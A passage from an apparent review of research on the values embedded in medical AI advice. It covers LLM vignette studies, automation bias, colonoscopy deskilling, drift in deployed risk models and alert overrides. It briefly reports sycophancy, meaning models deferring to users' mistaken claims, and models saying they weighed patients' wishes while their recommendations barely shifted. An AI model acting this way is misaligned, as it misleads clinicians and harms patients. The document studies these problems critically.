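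logit(*pᵢ*) = Σᵥ *wᵥ* · Δᵢᵥ,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers that chose the first option and *wᵥ* is the weight of principle *v*. A second formula converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%:

*πᵥ* = exp(*wᵥ* / *T*) / Σᵤ exp(*wᵤ* / *T*), with *T* = 0.262.

Autonomy had a 43.7% share in the physicians' pooled answers. Eight of the 12 models fell within the distance from this pooled profile that included 95% of individual physicians. The other four were GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, whose shares for autonomy ranged from 6.1% to 12.8%.

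These shares make the difference in behaviour look larger than it is. GPT-5.2's profile gives 6.1% to autonomy and 67.6% to beneficence. Inverting the second formula gives a difference between the two weights of 0.262 · ln(0.061 / 0.676), or about −0.63. If one option promotes only autonomy and the other only beneficence, the first formula predicts that GPT-5.2 will choose the autonomy option about 35% of the time, whereas a reader might expect about 8% from the shares alone.

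The labels also involve judgement. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the individual labels on average. Ranking the models by their distance from the physicians gave much the same order with the new labels, but the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The evidence that some models weigh values differently from these physicians is therefore stronger than the evidence that autonomy is the value they neglect.

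A model that departs from the physicians' choices could be better or worse than one that matches them. The panel was an unpaid convenience sample, mostly from academic medical centres, and doctors in another country might give autonomy less weight. The physicians answered without a time limit and away from the ward, which probably makes their choices a better guide to their values than overrides made during a busy shift. But they did not discuss the cases or hear from patients.

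Individual models were also much more consistent than the physicians as a group. A typical model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time in about 80% of the cases, while in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A patient who asks a second doctor may well get different advice, but if every clinic in a city uses the same assistant, its second opinion will usually repeat the first. The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, so the loss of variety would come from relying on one model rather than from similarity among models.

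### What a new version changes

When a supplier replaces the model behind an assistant, the values in its advice may change too. Chandak and colleagues, whose work OpenAI partly funded, tested this in July 2026 by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same 50 cases as GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. The share for autonomy rose from 6.1% to 12.0%, the share for justice fell from 14.2% to 5.9%, and the share for beneficence hardly changed. The most frequent recommendation changed in six cases. GPT-5.2's answers had been less consistent in about ten cases, and some of the six may be among them.

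The newer model was also closer to the physicians' pooled profile, at a distance of 0.141, down from 0.176. That put it just inside the cutoff of 0.147 that marked a model as an outlier. A hospital might welcome the change, but its system's balance of values would still have shifted without the hospital choosing it. Anyone who had assessed GPT-5.2 would need to repeat the assessment.

Better overall agreement with a clinical score can hide disagreement about particular risks. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to compare pairs of invented patients with type 1 diabetes, using summaries from continuous glucose monitors. From many such comparisons, they inferred how each model ranked the patients' glucose control, then compared the rankings with the time each patient's glucose spent in the target range and with the Glycemia Risk Index,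 a score based on clinicians' views of how bad different glucose levels are. Newer models agreed with the index more closely than older ones. But when the researchers varied the patients' profiles, models sometimes weighed mildly low and mildly high glucose differently from the index.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose experts consider one hour of mildly low glucose as bad as three hours of mildly high glucose, while a model treats an hour of either as equally bad. The experts and the model will still agree about most pairs of patients if one patient in each pair is clearly sicker. But if one patient is mildly low for an hour a day and another is mildly high for two, the experts will rate the first as worse and the model will rate the second as worse. Advice based on the model's ranking could allow more episodes of low glucose to avoid high ones, and an average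 correlation might barely reflect this difference.

### Advice after patients state their wishes

A model's starting balance would matter less if its advice adapted to each patient. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether advice adapts in this way, using two cases based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

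Four models each answered every case 13 times, once with no stated wishes and once with each of 12 statements of the patient's wishes. In one statement, the patient valued quality of life over length of life, and in another the reverse. Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). The sensitivity index is the size of the change in that rating divided by 4, the largest change possible. Because the index ignores direction, Basu also counted how often the rating moved the way the patient's statement implied, using the eight statements with a clear expected direction.

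| Model | Rating with no stated wishes | Average change in points | Sensitivity index | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

Every response from the four models included a claim to have taken the patient's values into account, but the ratings changed by only about half a point to one point. Basu's text describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but the index gives 13% to 27%. Statements about risk changed the ratings most, and statements about autonomy, such as how much the patient wanted to make the decision, changed them least. That may be partly because wanting to make the decision doesn't imply wanting more or less aggressive treatment.

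It is hard to say how large the changes should have been, because a patient with chest pain who prefers natural remedies may still need the same urgent tests. No clinicians judged how far the advice ought to move, and the models scored themselves, so a change of one point may not correspond to any real change in treatment. The scale also limited some changes more than others, since a model that started at 2 could become only one point more conservative, however cautious the patient was. The study used two cases and one answer per condition, so it is best read as a pilot.

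Chandak and colleagues ran a related test of three models on their 50 cases. They reversed the meaning of the phrases that expressed values, so that, for example, a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. The models departed from their usual answer in 23% of runs, compared with under 9% when the researchers only reworded the phrases and 3% when they repeated the original case. The models were therefore responding to the meaning of the phrases, not just their wording.

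The remaining 77% could reflect either a failure to adjust to the reversed phrases or reasonable decisions to keep the original option, since each case contains other considerations that may still favour it. Some of the reversed phrases also concerned values other than the patient's wishes. Physicians did not answer the reversed versions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 23%.

Both studies give reason to distrust a model's own account of its values. In the 50-case study, the written explanations usually covered values on both sides of the dilemma, but the recommendations hardly varied between runs. An assistant can therefore mention a patient's fear of side effects and still recommend what it would have recommended anyway. A doctor who reads only the explanation could easily believe that the patient's wishes had shaped the advice.

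Asking for more explanation may not help. Basu tried six changes to the instructions for GPT-5.2 on the heart case. Telling the model to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced its sensitivity, from 0.167 to 0.146. Telling it to score each treatment against several criteria raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, as did telling it to state its own default leaning before and after considering the patient's wishes. With eight statements, each increase amounts to one more change in the expected direction, and none of the six instructions produced a statistically significant improvement.

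### Fitting a model to one doctor's decisions

A hospital could also show a model examples of decisions the hospital approves of. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard Medical School, tested how well this worked with three models, using his own decisions as the target.

The task was to decide which of two patients a doctor should see first. In one case, a doctor with one free appointment tomorrow must choose between a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol and a 72-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes. Kohane chose between the patients in 200 invented pairs. Each model then judged the same pairs three times without guidance and three times after seeing his decisions on 100 other pairs.

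He combined two effects of these examples in an Alignment Compliance Index (ACI):

ACI = (*C*_after − *C*_before) + *λ* · (*P*_after − *P*_before).

*C* is the model's average agreement with the doctor, and *P* is the average agreement between repeated runs of the model. Kohane measured both with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that. He set *λ* to 1, which gives the two effects equal weight.

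| Model | Agreement with the doctor | Agreement between runs | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.26 | −0.14 → 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.09 → −0.16 | −0.37 |

The examples made two of the three models agree less with the doctor and answer less consistently. Only GPT-4o improved, and most of its gain in the index came from consistency. On the pairs that Kohane considered hard, GPT-4o was again the only model whose agreement rose.

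A model can also score well on the index when its answers become more consistent but worse. In another test, Kohane told the models to choose the patient who stood to gain more quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with its quality. GPT-4o's agreement with him fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but its three runs became identical, and it scored 1.07, the highest ACI in the study. A hospital using this index would need to examine its two parts separately to avoid an assistant that reliably contradicts its doctors' considered judgement.

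When Kohane asked the models to explain their choice between a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, all three cited "favoring the worst-off", but they did not all choose the same patient. GPT-4o and Claude put the cancer patient first because they treated her condition as more urgent, while Gemini put the older patient first because of age. A written instruction to help the worst-off would therefore not have resolved the main disagreement.

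Kohane also tested the effect of changing the doctor's priorities. He used 20 pairs of patients from groups with clearly different levels of illness, where the sicker patient should go first. After 81 examples, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.83, while Claude's was already perfect. He then changed the target so that any patient with eye pain took priority. Without examples, agreement dropped to 0.25 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for Claude. With examples, GPT-4o's agreement fell to 0.17 and Claude's stayed at 0.31.

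These models are old, and current ones may learn better from examples. Kohane also warned against using such a small sample to rank the models. But the experiment is a reason to retest a system whenever its target changes. A model that matches a department's priorities this year may not match them after the department revises them, and examples meant to correct the model can make the mismatch worse.

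Using one doctor's decisions also leaves open why his priorities should count. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to collect such decisions from many people, lay and professional. A planned part of it, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what people do (descriptive decisions) and what they think they ought to do (normative decisions). Comparing the two could help separate preferences from values.

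Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes a project that would test models in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and examine whether developers can adjust the models to local clinical values. Such adjustment could keep one country's priorities from becoming the default everywhere. It would also make it more important to decide which values the models should follow, since local practice may not reflect a considered view.

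### When the user is mistaken

A model that adapts readily to what users tell it may also adapt to their errors. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its judgement less sound. Training a model on users' ratings can encourage sycophancy if users rate answers that agree with them more highly. OpenAI withdrew a model in 2025 because it was sycophantic. In medicine the user is often a clinician, while the patient bears most of the harm from a bad answer.

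Consider an assistant that recommends a blood thinner for an 84-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls. The doctor might reply in any of these ways:

- "She understands the stroke risk, but she is far more afraid of a bleed."
- "She had a serious stomach bleed last week."
- "She has fallen twice, so a blood thinner is out of the question."

The assistant might withdraw its recommendation each time. Doing so could be a proper response to the patient's values after the first reply and to a new fact after the second. The third reply is based on the mistaken belief that falls alone rule out treatment, so the assistant should explain the mistake and keep its recommendation unless something else has changed.

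A test that only counts changed answers would miss this difference. Suppose one model changes its advice in 60 of 100 cases after hearing a relevant wish from the patient, and in 55 of 100 after a doctor's mistaken claim. A second model does so in 40 and 5 cases, respectively. The first seems more responsive to patients, but it changes its advice almost as often after a doctor's error. The second may sometimes give patients' wishes too little weight, but it seldom changes its advice after a doctor's error. Basu's index measures only responses to patients, so it would favour the first model. A fair test would need both kinds of statement in the same cases.

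Some evidence about outside influence comes from tests of accuracy. Basu cites work by Schmidgall and colleagues in which cognitive biases reduced language models' diagnostic accuracy by 10% to 26%. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, an assistant for consumers, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. ChatGPT Health was also susceptible to "social anchoring", in which an assessment shifts towards other people's opinions. Jia and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, a decision-support platform for physicians, and found that it erred on the safe side. That is reassuring about missed emergencies, but caution has drawbacks if it sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

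Those tests have a correct answer to score against, but deference is harder to recognise when the disagreement is about values. If the doctor writes that comfort matters more than survival at the patient's age, there may be no factual error to correct. How much comfort matters to this woman is mainly for her to say, so an assistant that adopts the doctor's view without asking for hers has deferred to the wrong person, even if its medical facts are right.

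The assistant often learns about the patient only through the doctor. A doctor who says "She wouldn't want the drug" may be reporting a conversation or guessing how one would go. The assistant could ask which it is, and whether the patient knew the risks when she decided. Requiring these questions for every prescription would soon annoy doctors, but they seem worth a few seconds when the answers would change a major treatment.

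Memory makes drift harder to test. The vignette studies examined answers to separate cases, but a deployed assistant may store months of one doctor's replies. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) found that, in non-clinical scenarios, the effects of steering a model towards a value often faded or reversed even within ten turns of a conversation. Neither kind of study measures drift over months of use.

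A hospital could measure the influence of a stored history by giving an assistant the same vignettes with and without it. If the assistant recommended a referral in 70 of 100 cases without the history and in 50 with it, and repeated runs ruled out chance, the history would account for the difference of 20 cases. Repeating the comparison every few months could show whether the gap was growing. The hospital would still have to ask why the doctor had refused the earlier referrals recorded in the history.

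## How clinicians' own preferences shift with use

A doctor who turns down a referral in her tenth month of using an assistant may be acting on views that its advice helped form in the first nine. If so, an assistant that learns from her decisions is partly learning from its own earlier advice.

Suppose that doctors, left to themselves, would give a blood thinner to 50 of 100 patients who have fallen, and a new tool recommends it for 40. The advice moves the doctors a fifth of the way toward the tool's figure, so they treat 48. The maker retrains the tool on those decisions, and it now recommends treating 48. If the doctors would still choose 50 on their own, they next treat 49 or 50, and after a few more rounds the tool matches their original preference. But if treating 48 has come to feel normal, the doctors and the tool agree and stay at 48. Two patients in every 100 then miss a drug the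 doctors would originally have given them, because the tool first recommended treating only 40. If the advice had moved the doctors halfway, five would miss it.

The outcome depends on whether using the tool changes what doctors would choose unaided, and such a change can have several causes. A doctor who prescribes treatment to fewer patients than she used to may have lost the skill of adjusting the dose. She may accept the tool's advice out of habit, without reading it, or follow it because she trusts it more than her own judgment. Her values have changed only if, given the same facts and time to think, she would now give more weight to a bleed relative to a stroke. All four causes would look alike in a record of her prescriptions, and most studies measure the first three.

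### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the uncritical acceptance of automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments on it. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer and gave them a suggested grade for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

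Experience helped, but not enough. These figures probably overstate the problem in practice, since no patient depended on the answers and a real product that erred in 12 of 40 cases would not stay in use for long. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't separate trust they developed during those cases from trust they already had.

A missing prompt can also mislead clinicians. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, it suggests that when a retrained system stops making a sound recommendation, clinicians may take the missing prompt as reassurance.

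Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. Another trial in Sánchez's review randomised 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received ordinary advice from a language model, and the other received advice with serious errors in three of six cases. Both groups could consult the model or ignore it. The group given the faulty advice reasoned less accurately. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training reduced the effect.

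*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise that much). Incorrect support made participants less accurate than they were alone. Sánchez reports that the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

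Physicians can also trust a model too little. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with access and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would have done much better if they had copied its answers.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who received the assessments from the notes of those who did not. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content, which seems too strong. Even if physicians had copied the assessments, the notes would look alike if the assessments usually matched what the physicians would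 have written anyway. The experiments with planted errors avoid this problem because a copied error can be identified.

### Negotiating over sepsis treatment

Treatment decisions with no known right answer are closer to the cases in which a system might influence clinicians' preferences. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied such decisions in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, using a model called the AI Clinician. It sorts intensive-care patients with sepsis into 750 states and picks one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for each state. It learned from past records which combinations were associated with lower mortality.

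Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each made decisions about four real patients while thinking aloud, one without the AI and three with different forms of its advice. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done. They then sorted the participants by how they used the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being swayed |
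| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts of the advice and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice fully or set it aside |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least some part of it every time |

Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference is about ten versus eight and could easily be due to chance. Explanations made the AI seem more useful and raised clinicians' confidence but hardly affected what they chose.

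The advice may still have influenced the clinicians less obviously. Without the AI, 63% of decisions matched most senior physicians' choice, compared with 50% with it. Part of this gap is expected, because the senior physicians' own unaided answers defined the majority choice. But of the 36 assisted decisions that differed from the majority, only six fully matched the AI's advice. If the advice caused the other 30, it did so by leading clinicians to doubt their first plans rather than to adopt the AI's in full.

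The recordings also suggest that advice has most influence when the decision is close. One clinician, who would have tried fluids first, accepted vasopressors because "it's a coin toss anyway". Another wanted to restart vasopressors but switched to fluids after a chart showed that few colleagues had restarted them in similar cases. The first was nearly indifferent and the second deferred to other people's habits, so neither had obviously changed their values. A system that repeatedly favored the same option in such decisions could still establish a new routine, but Sivaraman and colleagues could not have observed this in sessions that averaged about half an hour.

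Clinicians who negotiated made 36 assisted decisions. In 14 of these, they agreed with the system about either fluids or vasopressors but not both, so an accept-or-reject record would not show the part on which they agreed.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of change over a longer period comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on some dates and not on others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction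 with those from the three months after.

Detection fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger than those in the earlier one (a median of 59 years instead of 62), which would lower detection, but more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. However, the study had no comparison centres without AI, so a seasonal change or a shift in who was referred could explain some of the fall. The reason for referral was not recorded in more than a third of cases. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, were found about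 as often as before, which is reassuring.

The study set off a dispute over what had changed. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested "skill reallocation", meaning that endoscopists who can count on prompts may scan each frame less closely and spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the image when AI assisted them, and inferred that doctors were waiting for the software's marks. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, the unassisted groups in randomised trials may also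 have been affected, which would exaggerate the software's benefit.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then after its removal. Their measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

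| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group found more polyps while using the software. Neither group's results after removal differed significantly from its results before.

This is only a partial rebuttal. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested them after AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a habit of waiting for prompts better than a loss of skill. Their measure also leaves out the smallest growths, so it could miss a decline in detecting only those. For the experienced group, the odds after removal were 0.93 times the original, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This excludes a fall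 as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but allows a smaller one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Other studies suggest that doctors learn from using AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline over the three years after AI was introduced, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, although doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) also reported that endoscopists performed better later after AI-supported training, but they studied only six endoscopists.

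Whichever side is right, this dispute is about attention and skill. Missing more adenomas does not mean that an endoscopist cares less about cancer. But if the software's maker used her unassisted findings as the standard for retraining, the software may already have lowered that standard.

### Acceptance over months and years

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) looked at a much wider range of software in *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*. They grouped 67 papers on hospital systems by how long each system had been in use, from the first days to 18 years.

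Their results give some support to the idea that clinicians become better judges of a system as they use it. In the first six months, clinicians rarely expressed doubts about the accuracy of the data behind its recommendations. In studies two to five years after installation, they often said that they combined the advice with their own judgement and rejected it when the two conflicted. By their own account, then, clinicians became less dependent on the advice over time.

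Clinicians also seldom mentioned any effects of the system, good or bad, after the first year. Newton and colleagues suggest that a system may "disappear from view" as it becomes routine, though researchers may also have stopped asking. Routine use could reflect either careful judgement or habit.

The review compares different studies of different systems, so it can't show that the same clinicians changed. Software that has lasted five years may simply be better than software that hospitals abandoned after one. Only five of the papers reported results from more than one period, and none of those was designed to trace change. Most of the systems followed fixed rules, so the review provides little evidence about software that adapts to its users.

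Behrens, Noteboom and Brooks (2026), in *Provider Perspectives on Sociotechnical Alignment of Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US Veterans Affairs health system in 2022 and 2023 about clinical decision-support software. Pharmacy staff maintained the software and wrote its recommendations, and the clinicians used it selectively. They valued easy navigation, less manual data entry and explanations of how it produced its advice, and they complained of excessive alerts and screens they couldn't customise.

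Some clinicians also felt that the software dehumanised care and reduced their autonomy. These complaints are about values, whereas those about screens and alerts are mostly about convenience. Fewer alerts might please clinicians without giving them or their patients any more say. Behrens and colleagues interviewed each clinician only once, so they could not tell whether the balance between these concerns shifted with use.

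*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports a small set of trial interviews in which every participant said that AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers, and most did not fear losing their autonomy. A physician could sincerely hold that view and still accept nearly everything a system recommends.

### Learning or dependence

A rising acceptance rate can therefore mean that the advice has improved, that clinicians have learned when to trust it, or that they have stopped checking. To tell these apart, a hospital needs to know how often clinicians accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice. In this invented example, a tool gives 100 recommendations a year:

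| Situation | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% |
| Later, if clinicians have learned | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% |
| Later, if they have become dependent | 62 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80% |
| Later, if only the tool has improved | 72 of 96 | 2 of 4 | 74% |

The overall acceptance rate is the same whether clinicians have learned from the tool or become dependent on it, although dependent clinicians now accept almost every mistake. Measuring acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately requires either an independent review of the advice or a simulation with planted errors. Asking clinicians to record their own decision before they see the recommendation would also show whether they agreed with the tool or deferred to it.

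The other essential measure is how well clinicians perform without the tool. Researchers could test the same clinicians unassisted before the tool is introduced, during the period when they use it, and after a period without it. Clinicians who have learned from the tool should perform at least as well unassisted as they did before. If their unassisted performance falls during the period of use but recovers afterwards, habit is the likelier explanation, while a lasting decline suggests that they have lost skill. Testing colleagues who start using the tool later would reveal changes unrelated to it, which neither colonoscopy study could rule out.

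Detecting a change in values takes a different test, because a clinician can become more accurate and still come to weigh harms differently. None of these studies asked clinicians to make the same trade-off before and after months of use. For the blood-thinner tool, researchers could give doctors written cases before the tool arrives and again a year later, and have them answer without its help. Each case would state the risks of a stroke and a bleed with and without the drug, so the answers would depend much less on trust in the tool's estimates or skill with doses.

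A stronger version would randomly assign half the doctors to a tool that leans towards treatment and half to one that leans against it, in close cases where either choice is acceptable care. If the two groups' unaided answers then diverged, the advice would have changed their preferences. The researchers could then show each group the other's reasons and ask again. A difference that disappeared would probably have been habit, while one that remained would be better evidence that the doctors' values had changed.

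## What has been observed in deployed systems

Hospitals have used decision support for decades, so researchers can check their records to see whether the changes predicted by simulations also happen in practice. They have mostly used those records to study how accurate the systems are and how often clinicians follow them, both of which relate only indirectly to values.

### Accuracy when nobody changes the model

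The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs algorithm to score more than five million primary-care patients every week. The algorithm estimates each veteran's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, then ranks that risk against everyone else's on a scale from 0 to 99. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied version 2.5. Its developers fitted it to records from 2016, and the health service began using it in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied the original formula to the records for each December from 2016 to 2020, which produced 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans, and checked who had been hospitalized or died by the following March.

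Among veterans ranked in the top tenth, the share who later had one of these events fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of veterans without an event whom the score had put in the top tenth, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, which amounts to 18,288 more people. Most of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. The AUC stayed stable throughout, although the model became miscalibrated for the patients at highest risk.

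The model appears to be failing because the share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score found about 48% of these veterans in the first year and again in the last, but it always flags the top tenth of all veterans by risk, so more of the flags had to be wrong. This may be why the drift was no smaller when Kolla and colleagues refitted the model without the inputs that had changed most. Some of the "wrong" flags may also have correctly identified ill patients, since a veteran who stayed away from hospital during the pandemic could have been as ill as one admitted the year before.

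Choosing between a ranking and a fixed risk threshold involves a value judgment. A ranking selects a set number of people for extra attention, which suits a service with a fixed number of staff. With a threshold, the number varies because everyone above a set level of risk is selected. When the population's risk changed, the ranking kept the workload steady, but the level of risk that counted as "high" changed too.

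That slippage also affected a measure of the quality of care. Several offices of the health service track the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, which aims to relieve the symptoms and distress of serious illness. That share was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, but among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%. A manager looking only at the overall figure would have missed this change in who was getting the care. Some of the false positives may still have needed the visit, and good palliative care may have kept some out of hospital. Kolla and colleagues give results for all veterans together, so their study can't show whether the errors shifted towards particular groups, which is the most important question for research on values.

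A second study suggests accuracy can also decline without a pandemic. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after installation. During that time nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds.

| System | AUC before installation | AUC after six months or more | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after six months or more |
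|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope is *b* in the recalibration formula. A slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread out correctly, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. For the ward system, Kopanitsa also reports an intercept (*a* in the formula) of −0.36. With both numbers in the formula, a predicted risk of 80% becomes about 65%, and one of 5% becomes about 8%. A ward that reserved its emergency team for patients above a fixed risk would therefore have applied a different standard from the one it chose.

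Calibration also worsened first. In the first six months, the AUC of the ward and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, while their calibration slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86. This decline was associated much more strongly with gaps and delays in the data than with changes in patient demographics. Recent vital signs, laboratory results and unfinished notes were more often missing when the ward and sepsis models ran. Kopanitsa does not claim that the gaps caused the whole decline.

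The ward and sepsis systems recorded how often staff acknowledged or overrode their advice. These rates had almost no relation to the loss of calibration, so staff responses gave no clear sign that the models were becoming less trustworthy.

Kopanitsa does not name the systems, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check, and also excludes any system that had been retrained or given a new threshold. Both studies therefore cover locked models whose surroundings changed. They show that hospitals cannot preserve a chosen balance of harms by leaving the software alone, but they provide no evidence about systems that learn.

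### What override rates conceal

Clinicians' responses are the most plentiful data hospitals have on decision support. The often-quoted range for override rates, 46.2% to 96.2%, comes from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies of medication alerts. In a later study of two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%.

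*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites work by Topaz and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 86.3% of drug-allergy alerts. The override rate increased over the years, but the rate alone can't show why.

In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists, physicians or nurses also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. Two of the studies found similar override rates but very different shares of appropriate overrides. In one, by Cho and colleagues, outpatient clinicians overrode 78% of alerts about drug doses for patients with poor kidney function, and reviewers approved of only 29% of those overrides. In the other, by Nanji and colleagues, hospital clinicians overrode 82% of drug-allergy alerts, and reviewers approved of almost 97%. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about 55 of every 100 kidney alerts but only about three of every 100 allergy alerts.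 A system that learned from override rates alone would treat the two kinds almost identically. If it silenced both, it would spare clinicians the nuisance of the allergy alerts but also remove kidney warnings that most patients needed.

Reviewers' judgements are also an imperfect standard. In two studies of intensive care from 2016 and 2017, reviewers judged 0% and 82% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts to be appropriate. Clinicians can hardly have differed that much, so the reviewers probably used different criteria. Many studies accepted "will monitor" as a good reason to override an alert, but giving that reason does not show that the clinician then monitored the patient.

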